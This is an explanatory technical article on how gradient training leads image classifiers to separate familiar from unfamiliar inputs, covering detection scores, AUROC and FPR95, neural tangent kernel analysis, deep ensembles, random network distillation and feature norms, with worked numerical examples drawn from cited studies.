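# How neural networks come to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs during gradient training

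## Familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and how separation is measured

A neural network classifier is trained on labelled examples to assign each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Inputs from the same source as those examples are called in-distribution (ID), or familiar, while inputs from another source, usually of a class not on the list, are called out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these", so it assigns unfamiliar inputs to its classes too. But its internal activity and outputs often differ enough between familiar and unfamiliar inputs for a simple threshold to separate many of them. The task of separating them is called OOD detection.

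### A classifier and its training

Most classifiers have two parts, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, write as an encoder followed by a linear head. The encoder, or feature extractor, is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last of these layers produces a list of numbers $h(x)$ for the input $x$, called the feature vector. The output layer then computes one number per class:

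$$z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight vector for class $c$, $b_c$ is a constant offset, and $z_c$ is the logit for that class. Apart from the offset, a logit is large when the feature vector is long and points in nearly the same direction as $w_c$. The length of the feature vector is called the feature norm.

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

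Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. So do logits of 12, 11 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

The usual measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The weights start as random numbers, so at first the outputs carry no information about the labels. Gradient descent then computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

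The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus one for the correct class, and the predicted probability for every other class. If the first class is correct in the example above, the derivatives are about −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so a step pushes the first logit up and the other two down. To update the output weights, gradient descent multiplies each derivative by the feature vector, so examples with badly wrong predictions and long feature vectors move these weights most. Training repeats such steps many times over small batches of data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained the smaller image networks in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection, for 100 passes through the data, in batches of 128 or 256 images.

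Over a training set of $N$ examples the full loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

and every $x_i$ in it is an ID input. Suppose someone could change the network's output on every picture of an aeroplane while leaving its outputs on the training images alone. If the training set held no aeroplanes, $L$ would stay exactly the same. The loss therefore dictates no particular response to an OOD input. Whatever response appears is a by-product of fitting the ID data, since the same weights process both.

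Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that one should not count on training to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs as a by-product. For example, training a network to tell cars from trucks does not reward it for learning what distinguishes a dog from both. If the dog shares a feature that distinguishes trucks from cars, the network may label it a truck with high confidence. Separation is therefore not guaranteed, but the argument leaves open how often it occurs anyway and what produces it during training.

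### New classes, changed conditions, near and far

"Another source" can mean two things. The input may belong to a class that the training labels do not include, which is called semantic shift, or it may belong to a familiar class but come from unfamiliar conditions, which is called covariate shift. For a network trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, one test of semantic shift is SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other categories. A standard test of covariate shift for the same network is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including several forms of blur, to ordinary ImageNet pictures. Using a different camera also changes the conditions. In one dataset from the *WILDS* (2020) collection, networks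 are trained on photographs from some wildlife cameras and tested on photographs from others, with the same 182 animal species as labels.

Most work on OOD detection concerns new classes. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry picture of a dog as ID because a dog classifier should still call it a dog. Formally, they call a distribution over inputs and labels OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the ID distribution has almost none. By this definition, pictures of cars are OOD for an animal dataset. The definition depends only on the data, not on how different two pictures look or how a network responds to them.

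The terms near and far OOD describe how closely unfamiliar inputs resemble the familiar ones. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, forms a near pair with CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes. Both sets come from the same larger collection, so their images are similar in style. CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, form a far pair because their images differ in both subject and low-level statistics.

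Studies use different criteria to classify test sets as near or far. Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets for CIFAR by content, but grouped those for ImageNet by how well existing detectors did on them, so the far sets for ImageNet are easier partly because of how they were grouped. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured distances between datasets using CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions. By that measure, SVHN is at a middle distance from CIFAR-10 and far from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

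### From a response to a measurement

A detection score reduces the network's response to an input to one number, and higher values are taken as a sign of familiarity. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest $p_c$, often called the network's confidence. MaxLogit is the largest $z_c$. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for problems with many similar classes, where softmax can spread probability thinly among them. The two scores can disagree, since logits of 2, 1 and 0 and logits of 12, 11 and 10 have the same MSP, about 0.67, but MaxLogit values of 2 and 12.

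Researchers evaluate a score by computing it for ID test inputs and OOD inputs and comparing the two groups. The most common summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold is lowered. The AUROC equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ordering.

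Suppose four ID inputs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55, and four OOD inputs score 0.85, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. These inputs form sixteen pairs of one ID input and one OOD input.

| ID score | OOD scores below it | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.85, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 0.50, 0.40 | 2 |

Thirteen of the sixteen pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 81%. A tie would count as half a pair.

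The other common measure, FPR95, uses the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that this threshold also accepts, so lower is better. With only four ID inputs, the threshold must accept all of them, so it is 0.55. Two of the four OOD inputs score above that, so FPR95 is 50%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and a poor FPR95 because AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD inputs, while FPR95 depends on where the lowest-scoring ID inputs fall. Suppose 94 of 100 ID inputs score above every OOD input and the other 6 score below every OOD input. The AUROC is 94%. But to accept 95 of the ID inputs, the threshold must be low enough to include one of those 6, which means it also accepts every OOD input, so the FPR95 is 100%.

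Real networks show milder versions of this. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested MSP on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped TinyImageNet pictures as the OOD set. AUROC was 95.3% and FPR95 was 34.7%. With a CIFAR-100 network, AUROC was almost the same for cropped TinyImageNet pictures (83.0%) and uniform random noise (83.2%), but FPR95 was 67.8% for the pictures and 88.3% for the noise.

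Published FPR95 figures don't always measure the same quantity. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that some papers treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

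They also stress that AUROC does not measure the size of the gap between the two groups. A detector gets 100% whether its ID scores all lie just above its OOD scores or far above them. The average gap between ID and OOD scores can therefore widen during training while AUROC stays the same or even falls.

### The first measurements

Early evidence suggested that a network's confidence did little to identify unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran an evolutionary search against an ImageNet classifier and a digit classifier trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The search mutated images and kept a new version if the network assigned some class a higher probability than any earlier image had. For the digit classifier, fewer than 50 generations produced images that looked like static but were classified as digits with at least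 99.99% confidence. For the ImageNet classifier, a search that altered pixels independently reached a median confidence of only about 22% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. A search that favoured regular patterns reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations.

These experiments showed that a search can find unrecognisable images that a network confidently misclassifies. But the search selected images for high confidence, so they don't indicate how a network responds to an unfamiliar, unoptimised photograph.

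Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) measured that more ordinary case in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They fed whole datasets of unfamiliar inputs to trained networks and recorded MSP. The confidence figures were again misleading if taken at face value. An MNIST classifier gave random noise 91% confidence on average, more than the 86% it averaged on real digits that it misclassified. But most digits scored higher still, and MSP separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. The AUROC was 95% for a CIFAR-10 network and photographs of scenes, and 85% for handwritten digits against typeface characters.

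A probability that is useless as a measure of certainty can still rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones much more often than chance. The ranking was weaker when the familiar and unfamiliar inputs were similar. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text separated newspaper text from weblog text with an AUROC of only 61%, and Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the weblog text as unusually close to the training text.

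Larger benchmarks have since confirmed the basic effect and its limits. Zhang and colleagues found that MSP had AUROCs of 88% on near and 91% on far OOD sets for networks trained on CIFAR-10. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were 80% on near sets and 78% on far ones, so inputs farther from the training data are not always easier to detect. Li and colleagues tested 14 models with ImageNet-1K as the familiar data and found that FPR95 averaged more than 60% for scores computed from the logits, including MSP and MaxLogit.

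### Different features and different scores

A poor result of this kind has two possible explanations, and discussions of OOD detection often don't distinguish between them. The feature vectors of ID and OOD inputs may be practically the same, in which case no score computed from them can separate the inputs. Or the vectors may differ in a way that the chosen score doesn't capture.

Li and colleagues separated the two experimentally. They took networks trained on ImageNet-1K and, for each OOD dataset, trained a second, linear classifier on feature vectors labeled ID or OOD. This "oracle" is trained with labels that no real detector has. Its performance on held-out data estimates how much the features differ between ID and OOD inputs, and on the harder OOD datasets it still made clear errors. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is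 a little too strong, since a linear classifier can miss differences that a nonlinear one could detect.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average, allowing for the spread of the ID features. Restricting the calculation to the directions most useful for a given OOD dataset raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The features already contained the useful information, but directions that did not help had diluted it. However, choosing the useful directions required OOD data, and the best choice for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

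In another test, the features themselves were the problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell apart aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which does not require learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they then gave it dogs, the features overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

MSP and MaxLogit are both calculated from the feature vector, so a high AUROC for either shows that the features of ID and OOD inputs differ. A low AUROC is ambiguous. If MaxLogit separates the two groups less well at the end of training than halfway through, their features may have moved closer together, or they may still differ in directions that have little effect on the largest logit.

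## The random start and the first gradient steps

The same random initial weights could be trained on pictures of digits or pictures of clothes. The untrained network may give the two kinds of picture slightly different feature vectors, but this difference can't mark either kind as familiar, because nobody has yet chosen which to train on.

The initial differences also tend to be small. In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) passed ID and OOD images through untrained networks and plotted the feature vectors along their two main directions of variation. They used LeNet, a small image classifier, with MNIST digits as ID data and FashionMNIST clothing images as OOD data. They also used ResNet-34, a 34-layer classifier, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data. In both networks, the ID and OOD features clustered together around one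 point. They report the same pattern for most popular architectures. They observed this with common ways of drawing the random weights and do not prove that it must hold.

### How a gradient step moves an input it never used

A gradient step uses only training examples, but it changes weights that process every input. To see how far it moves the feature vector $h(x)$ of an arbitrary input $x$, let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of $h(x)$ with respect to the feature extractor's weights $\theta$. Let $g_m$, the error signal for training example $x_m$, be the derivative of the loss with respect to that example's feature vector. It points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest.

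By the chain rule, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_m J(x_m)^\top g_m$$

For a small step, the feature vector of $x$ changes by approximately $J(x)\,\Delta\theta$. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

$$\Delta h(x) \approx -\eta \sum_m J(x)\,J(x_m)^\top g_m$$

If the steps become very small and very frequent, the approximation becomes exact. With the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time, the speed of the feature vector is

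$$\frac{dh_t(x)}{dt} = -\sum_m \Theta_t(x, x_m)\, g_m, \qquad \Theta_t(x, x_m) = J_t(x)\,J_t(x_m)^\top$$

$\Theta_t$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how similar two inputs are by how much a gradient step on one changes the output (here, the features) for the other.

The simplest case is a model with a single output $w \cdot x$. Its derivative with respect to the weights is $x$, so the gradient similarity of two images is the dot product of their pixels. If every pixel that is nonzero in one image is zero in the other, the dot product is zero, and training on the first image leaves the output for the second unchanged. In a deep network, the similarity is a sum over all the weights, and it is large when two inputs activate many of the same units and affect the output through them in the same way.

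The error signals $g_m$ do not depend on the input $x$ being considered, so the network's outputs for two inputs change at different speeds only because the inputs' gradient similarities to the training examples differ. A new picture of a digit usually has high gradient similarity to many training digits, so its output moves with theirs. The output for a picture of a shoe usually moves less because its similarity to the training digits is lower.

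An input may hardly move because it has low similarity to the training examples or because the vectors in the sum cancel. For example, an input that is equally similar to training examples of two classes may receive two opposite pushes. Unfamiliar inputs can still move somewhat. If a gradient step changes a constant offset in the feature layer, it shifts that layer's values for every input by the same amount, before the nonlinear function is applied.

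Huang and colleagues measured these speeds while training LeNet on MNIST. At step 0, the features of digit and clothing images were indistinguishable. The digit features then moved faster, which soon separated the two groups. By the end of training, the digit features had moved away from the initial cluster, while the clothing features remained near it.

### Distance from the starting point as a detection score

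If all inputs start near one point $F^*$ and unfamiliar inputs stay there, distance from that point should indicate familiarity. Huang and colleagues call $F^*$ the feature space singularity and define the score

$$\text{FSSD}(x) = \lVert h(x) - F^* \rVert$$

where $h$ is the trained feature extractor. If every input started exactly at $F^*$, the score would equal the net distance that training had moved it.

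They estimate $F^*$ by feeding images of uniform random noise to the trained network and averaging the feature vectors. Noise is about as unlike the training data as an image can be, so its features should have moved very little. Using the trained network also helps because any shift common to all inputs affects the noise features too, so it largely cancels when the distance is computed. For data without a natural equivalent of noise images, they suggest averaging the features of known OOD examples.

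In a network trained on photographs of celebrities, pictures without faces scored closest to $F^*$, followed by pictures of things that resemble faces, then low-quality photographs of faces, then good ones.

The full method takes a weighted sum of the distances from all layers and slightly alters each test image in the direction that increases its distance. Huang and colleagues compared it with MSP and a method based on the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives AUROC in percent.

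| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | MSP | Mahalanobis | FSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 77.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet dogs | Other ImageNet pictures | 88.5 | 83.3 | 93.1 |
| Sharp photographs of faces | Blurry photographs of faces | 71.7 | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Web photographs of celebrities | Video frames of faces | 60.0 | 82.5 | 86.7 |
| Bacterial DNA found before 2011 | Bacterial DNA found after 2016 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 74.8 |

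The comparison with MSP somewhat favors the new score, because Huang and colleagues chose the layer weights and the size of the alteration using validation data that included OOD examples from the same pair of datasets, whereas MSP has nothing to tune. The Mahalanobis method received the same tuning, so the last two columns make a fairer comparison. The results are for a tuned combination of layers, so they don't show how well distance from the start works in the last layer alone.

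CIFAR-10 and SVHN had different distances in every layer, but dogs and other ImageNet pictures had similar distances in the early layers, probably because both come from ImageNet and share low-level statistics. Each layer has its own tangent kernel, so two inputs can be similar in one layer and dissimilar in another.

### The solution when the kernel is fixed

The equation for the speed is hard to solve because the kernel depends on the weights, which change throughout training. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) studied the limit of infinite width, where this difficulty disappears. As layers become wider, each weight needs to move less to fit the data. In the limit, the kernel keeps its initial value throughout training, and that value is the same for every random draw of the weights.

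Take a network with a single output $f(x)$ and a squared loss, half the sum of $(f(x_m) - y_m)^2$ over the training examples. The error signal is then simply $f(x_m) - y_m$. Writing $X$ for the list of training inputs and $Y$ for their targets, the output at time $t$ is

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\right)\left(Y - f_0(X)\right)$$

The last factor is the initial error on the training set. The factor before it grows from zero to one as training corrects that error. The two kernel terms determine how much of the correction applies to $x$, accounting for similarities among the training points.

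With one training point $x_1$, scaled to have similarity 1 with itself, and an input $x$ with similarity $k$ to it, the formula reduces to

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + k\left(1 - e^{-\eta t}\right)\left(y_1 - f_0(x_1)\right)$$

Suppose the initial output on the training point is 0.1 and the target is 1, so training must correct an error of 0.9. By the end, the output on an input with similarity 0.9 to the training point has moved by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the output on an input with similarity 0.1 has moved by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The first output moves nine times as far as the second from the first step onward. At $\eta t = 1$, when training has corrected about 63% of the error, the movements are about 0.51 and 0.06.

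An input with zero similarity to the training data keeps its initial output, whatever the target and however long training lasts. So on inputs unlike the training data, the output of such a network is mostly left over from its random initialization. In a single network, a leftover output of 0.6 looks the same as a learned output of 0.6.

### Disagreement between networks

Training a second network from another random start can show how much of a network's output is left over from its initialization. In the example below, two networks learn the same training point with target 1. The initial outputs are made up for illustration, and the final ones are calculated from the formula.

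| Input | Similarity to training point | Network A, start to end | Network B, start to end | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training point | 1.0 | 0.10 to 1.00 | −0.20 to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Similar input | 0.9 | 0.20 to 1.01 | −0.10 to 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Dissimilar input | 0.1 | −0.40 to −0.31 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.93 |

For the similar input, training shrinks the gap between the networks from 0.30 to 0.03. For the dissimilar one, the gap barely changes.

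The general case has the same structure. If $a(x)$ stands for $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$, the output after training is

$$f_\infty(x) = a(x)\,Y + \left[f_0(x) - a(x)\,f_0(X)\right]$$

The first term depends only on the kernel and the targets, so it is the same for every network. The bracket depends on the random start. On a training point it is zero, so all networks give the same output. Where $x$ has zero similarity to every training point, the bracket equals $f_0(x)$, and the outputs vary as much as they did before training. Lee and colleagues derived the Gaussian distribution of the trained outputs over random starts and found that it described the spread among real finite-width networks well.

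Researchers were using this disagreement before they had the theory. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes deep ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of several copies of a network trained on the same data with different random starts and different orders of examples. In ensembles trained on MNIST digits, adding networks spread the averaged probabilities for pictures of letters more evenly across the classes, while predictions on digits stayed concentrated on one class. The results were similar with SVHN as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar.

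In *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kobayashi and Vilimelis Aceituno (2022) identified two kinds of noise in finite networks that contribute to ensemble variance. Each affects where the variance is high in a different way. In realistic networks, both still mattered after training, and removing part of the noise improved OOD detection. When the kernel changes during training, ensemble members may also disagree because they have learned different class features.

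### Random network distillation

Random network distillation measures the same leftovers with only two networks. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a way to make game-playing agents explore. One network, the target, keeps its random weights fixed. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the inputs the agent has already met. The remaining difference between their outputs measures novelty, and the agent earns a reward for reaching situations where it is large. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, where ordinary rewards are rare, the paper's best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

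To test the idea in isolation, they trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit from MNIST, keeping the total number of images constant. As the other digit's share of the training images rose, the predictors' error on new images of that digit fell.

Burda and colleagues considered an obvious objection. The predictor could in principle copy the target perfectly on all inputs, since a network with exactly the target's weights would do so, and then the error would be zero everywhere. They answered that standard gradient training did not generalise this far in the MNIST experiment. The fixed-kernel formula gives a reason. Let $e(x)$ be the predictor's output minus the target's. Training pushes $e$ towards zero on the training inputs, so

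$$e_\infty(x) = e_0(x) - a(x)\,e_0(X)$$

Suppose the only training point has an initial error of 0.6. An input with similarity 0.9 to that point and an initial error of 0.5 ends with an error of 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.04. An input with similarity 0.1 and an initial error of −0.8 ends at −0.8 − 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.86. The predictor had no information about the target's output at this second input, and training on the first point hardly changed its prediction there.

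This expression has the same form as the bracket in the formula for ensembles, except that $e_0$ is the difference between two independent random networks, so its variance is twice as large. Burda and colleagues had suggested a link between distillation error and ensemble variance. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, half the squared distillation error, averaged over random starts, equals the variance of an ensemble. They also proved a version for finite ensembles, in which half the mean squared error of a predictor with $K$ outputs has the same probability distribution as the sample variance of $K+1$ separately trained networks.

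Zanger and colleagues checked the prediction on small networks with 10 training points and 5,000 test points, and the discrepancy between the two measures fell steeply as the networks became wider. Their proof assumes a fixed training set, training on all the data at once in tiny steps, and a kernel that never changes. They leave open how far the equivalence holds in networks that learn features.

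In practice, the prediction error seems to be an imperfect measure of novelty. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that the method needs a suitably initialised random target and that the novelty signal disappears over time as the predictor adapts and generalises. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) adds that the error does not correspond to a count of visits, and that how fast it fades depends on the details of training.

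### Does disagreement help in practice?

If dissimilar inputs keep their random outputs, disagreement within an ensemble should be a good OOD signal. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found much less support for this than many had expected. They split an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the diversity of their predictions, then tested ensembles of ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet.

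Diversity was higher on OOD data. But when Abe and colleagues compared ID and OOD inputs on which the individual members were equally uncertain, diversity differed by at most a few percentage points. Disagreement therefore added little to what the members' own uncertainty already indicated. The researchers also showed that exact Bayesian inference, the ideal case, does give the expected higher variance on OOD data after a comparable adjustment, an effect that real ensembles fail to reproduce.

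Their OOD sets contained the same classes as the training data, but photographed, collected or corrupted differently (covariate shift), so the results did not show whether disagreement would do better on new classes. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with five networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes and nine OOD sets. Disagreement did worse than the entropy of a single network's probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. The mean FPR95 was 78.8% for disagreement and 62.1% for entropy. On iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, the figures were 90.1% and 59.2%.

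Their explanation is that networks can disagree strongly about probabilities only if each of them is confident. On most OOD images, the individual networks were unsure, so their predictions were all nearly uniform and therefore similar. Disagreement did best on ImageNet-O, a set of OOD images selected because a trained network classifies them confidently.

This helps reconcile the result with the kernel theory, which concerns raw outputs under a squared loss. Suppose two networks retain small random logits on an unfamiliar input. The first network's logits are 0.2, −0.1 and 0, and the second's are −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The logits are unrelated, but softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.39, 0.29 and 0.32 for the first network and 0.27, 0.40 and 0.33 for the second. Both predictions are close to uniform, so a measure based on probabilities shows little disagreement.

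Ensembles still improved detection in these experiments, but for a different reason. Averaging a good single-network score over the five members cancels some of their individual mistakes. When Xia and Bouganis averaged the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number, mean FPR95 fell from 47.7% to 43.4%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found similar features in networks that differ only in their random start. The study compared pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each pair, the researchers fitted a linear map with an offset from one network's features to the other's on a few training images, then measured how well the features of each test image matched. On a scale from 0 to 1, two networks with different starts scored about 0.86. When one network was instead trained by a different method,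 without labels, the pair scored about 0.09. Ensembles that mixed training methods were better at OOD detection than ordinary ensembles.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, counted how many different classes five ImageNet networks predicted for the same picture. An ordinary ensemble averaged 1.05 classes on familiar pictures and 1.23 on OpenImages pictures of other classes. Its networks shared all but their last two layers, and this sharing must explain part of their agreement. One ensemble trained to disagree on difficult training examples averaged 1.36 classes on familiar pictures and 4.11 on unfamiliar ones, and disagreement became a useful score for detecting unfamiliar pictures.

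These results largely support Abe and colleagues' objection for ordinary ensembles. Disagreement can be informative, but in large image classifiers the random start alone doesn't produce enough of it.

### Where the account stops

The equation for the speed of a feature vector holds at any width, but the assumption that the kernel stays fixed fails in ordinary networks. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images and found that the relative change in the kernel shrank roughly in proportion to one over the width. Wide networks can therefore come close to the theory. But a network with a fixed kernel learns no new features and only reweights the similarities it had at the start. When a practical network learns features, gradient steps change which inputs count as similar. An input that hardly moved at first may then move a good deal later, so the initial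 kernel can explain the first separation but does not determine the final one.

Gradient similarity also doesn't always match similarity in meaning. In the letter experiment of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the ensemble members agreed most on the letter I. It belongs to an unfamiliar class but looks like the digit 1, so the network's output for it is likely to change along with its outputs for the training images. The reverse can also happen when a familiar object in an unusual setting shares few active units with the training examples. Scores that use gradients directly, such as GradPCA, also depend on which inputs the network treats as similar.

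## Why learned features respond weakly to unfamiliar inputs

The initial kernel explains why unfamiliar inputs lag behind in the first gradient steps. After that, the weights change a great deal. Layers come to amplify the input directions that helped to fit the training data, while many other directions stay almost as weak as they were at the random start. An input that lies mostly in these weak directions gets a weak response.

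### How weights grow along the training data

In a simple example, a model has a single output $w \cdot x$, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Every training input equals $u$ and has the target 1. Random initialization happens to set the weights to $w = 0.01u + 0.01v$.

With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is $(w \cdot u - 1)\,u$. It points along $u$, so gradient descent never changes the component of $w$ along $v$. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves the remaining error. The table shows how the response changes for a familiar input, $u$, and for an unfamiliar one, $0.3u + 0.95v$, which also has a length of about one.

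| Stage | Weight along $u$ | Weight along $v$ | Response to $u$ | Response to $0.3u + 0.95v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| After one step | 0.505 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.16 |
| After two steps | 0.753 | 0.01 | 0.753 | 0.24 |
| End | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.31 |

At the start of training, the unfamiliar input has the slightly larger response. By the end, its response is less than a third of the familiar input's, and nearly all of it comes from the small part the unfamiliar input shares with the training data. The large component along $v$ contributes less than 0.01. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, would reduce that contribution further, because there is no gradient along $v$ to offset the shrinkage.

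Part of this holds exactly in deep networks. The gradient for the weights of a fully connected first layer is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by an error signal. These weights therefore get no gradient along any direction orthogonal to every training input. The same is true of deeper layers, with the feature vectors from the layer below in place of the inputs.

How much an unfamiliar input overlaps with the learned directions has to be measured. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a random unit vector in that space typically has a component of only about 0.02 along any given direction. But photographs all have edges and smooth areas, so a photograph of an unfamiliar object overlaps with the training data far more than random noise does.

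Thresholds can widen the gap from layer to layer. Suppose a layer subtracts 0.2 from its input and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A familiar response of 1 becomes 0.8, and an unfamiliar response of 0.31 becomes 0.11. If the next layer multiplies both responses by 1.25, subtracts 0.2 and applies ReLU again, the familiar response is still 0.8 and the unfamiliar one is zero. Training may not produce such offsets, so measurements are needed to determine whether real networks behave this way.

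### The feature norm as a hidden confidence

Several research groups had noticed that trained networks give familiar inputs larger feature norms. One proposed explanation was that lowering the cross-entropy loss increases the feature norms of the training data. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) found that this could not be the general explanation. When they trained a network with weight decay, feature norms fell overall, yet familiar and unfamiliar inputs still separated.

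Their own explanation treats the norm as the confidence of a second classifier, hidden in the layer. By "norm" they mean the sum of the absolute activations, $\lVert a \rVert_1$, rather than the vector's length. The theorem covers fully connected networks with ReLU or similar functions. For a given input, each ReLU unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, so everything between a hidden layer $a$ and the logits acts as a single matrix, $z = C(x)\,a$. Replacing each entry of this matrix with +1 if it is positive and −1 otherwise gives the hidden classifier. If $b_k$ is its row for class $k$, the hidden logit $b_k \cdot a$ satisfies

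$$0 \;\le\; \lVert a \rVert_1 - b_k \cdot a \;\le\; \lVert a \rVert_\infty \,\lVert \text{sign}(a) - b_k \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert a \rVert_\infty$ is the largest activation and $\text{sign}$ turns zeros into −1. Take the activations (3, 2, 0, 1), whose norm is 6. The row (1, 1, −1, 1) has +1 exactly where a unit is active, and its hidden logit is also 6. The row (1, −1, −1, 1) disagrees in one place, and its hidden logit is only 2.

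Park and colleagues prove that the feature norm converges to the largest hidden logit if training aligns the features closely enough with the row of $C(x)$ for the correct class and turns them far enough from the other rows. They then argue that an OOD input has a smaller feature norm than any ID input if its hidden confidence is low enough.

The proof assumes the alignment instead of deriving it from gradient descent, and it takes the low confidence on OOD inputs from earlier theory, which has its own conditions. The inequality also allows a small hidden logit together with a large norm, as the second row in the example shows, so a small logit implies a small norm only if the signs roughly agree for OOD inputs too. The theorem links small norms to low confidence but does not explain why training produces either.

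In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the hidden classifiers became more accurate during training, and the gap between the norm and the largest hidden logit shrank. The researchers then trained a ResNet-18 on the same images with five different sets of labels.

| Labels for the CIFAR-10 pictures | Norm separates OOD pictures from training pictures | Separation carries over to new CIFAR-10 pictures |
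|---|---|---|
| The usual ten classes | Yes | Yes |
| One class per picture, with altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| One class per picture, without copies | Yes | No |
| Two classes assigned at random | Yes | No |
| One class for everything | No | Nothing to carry over |

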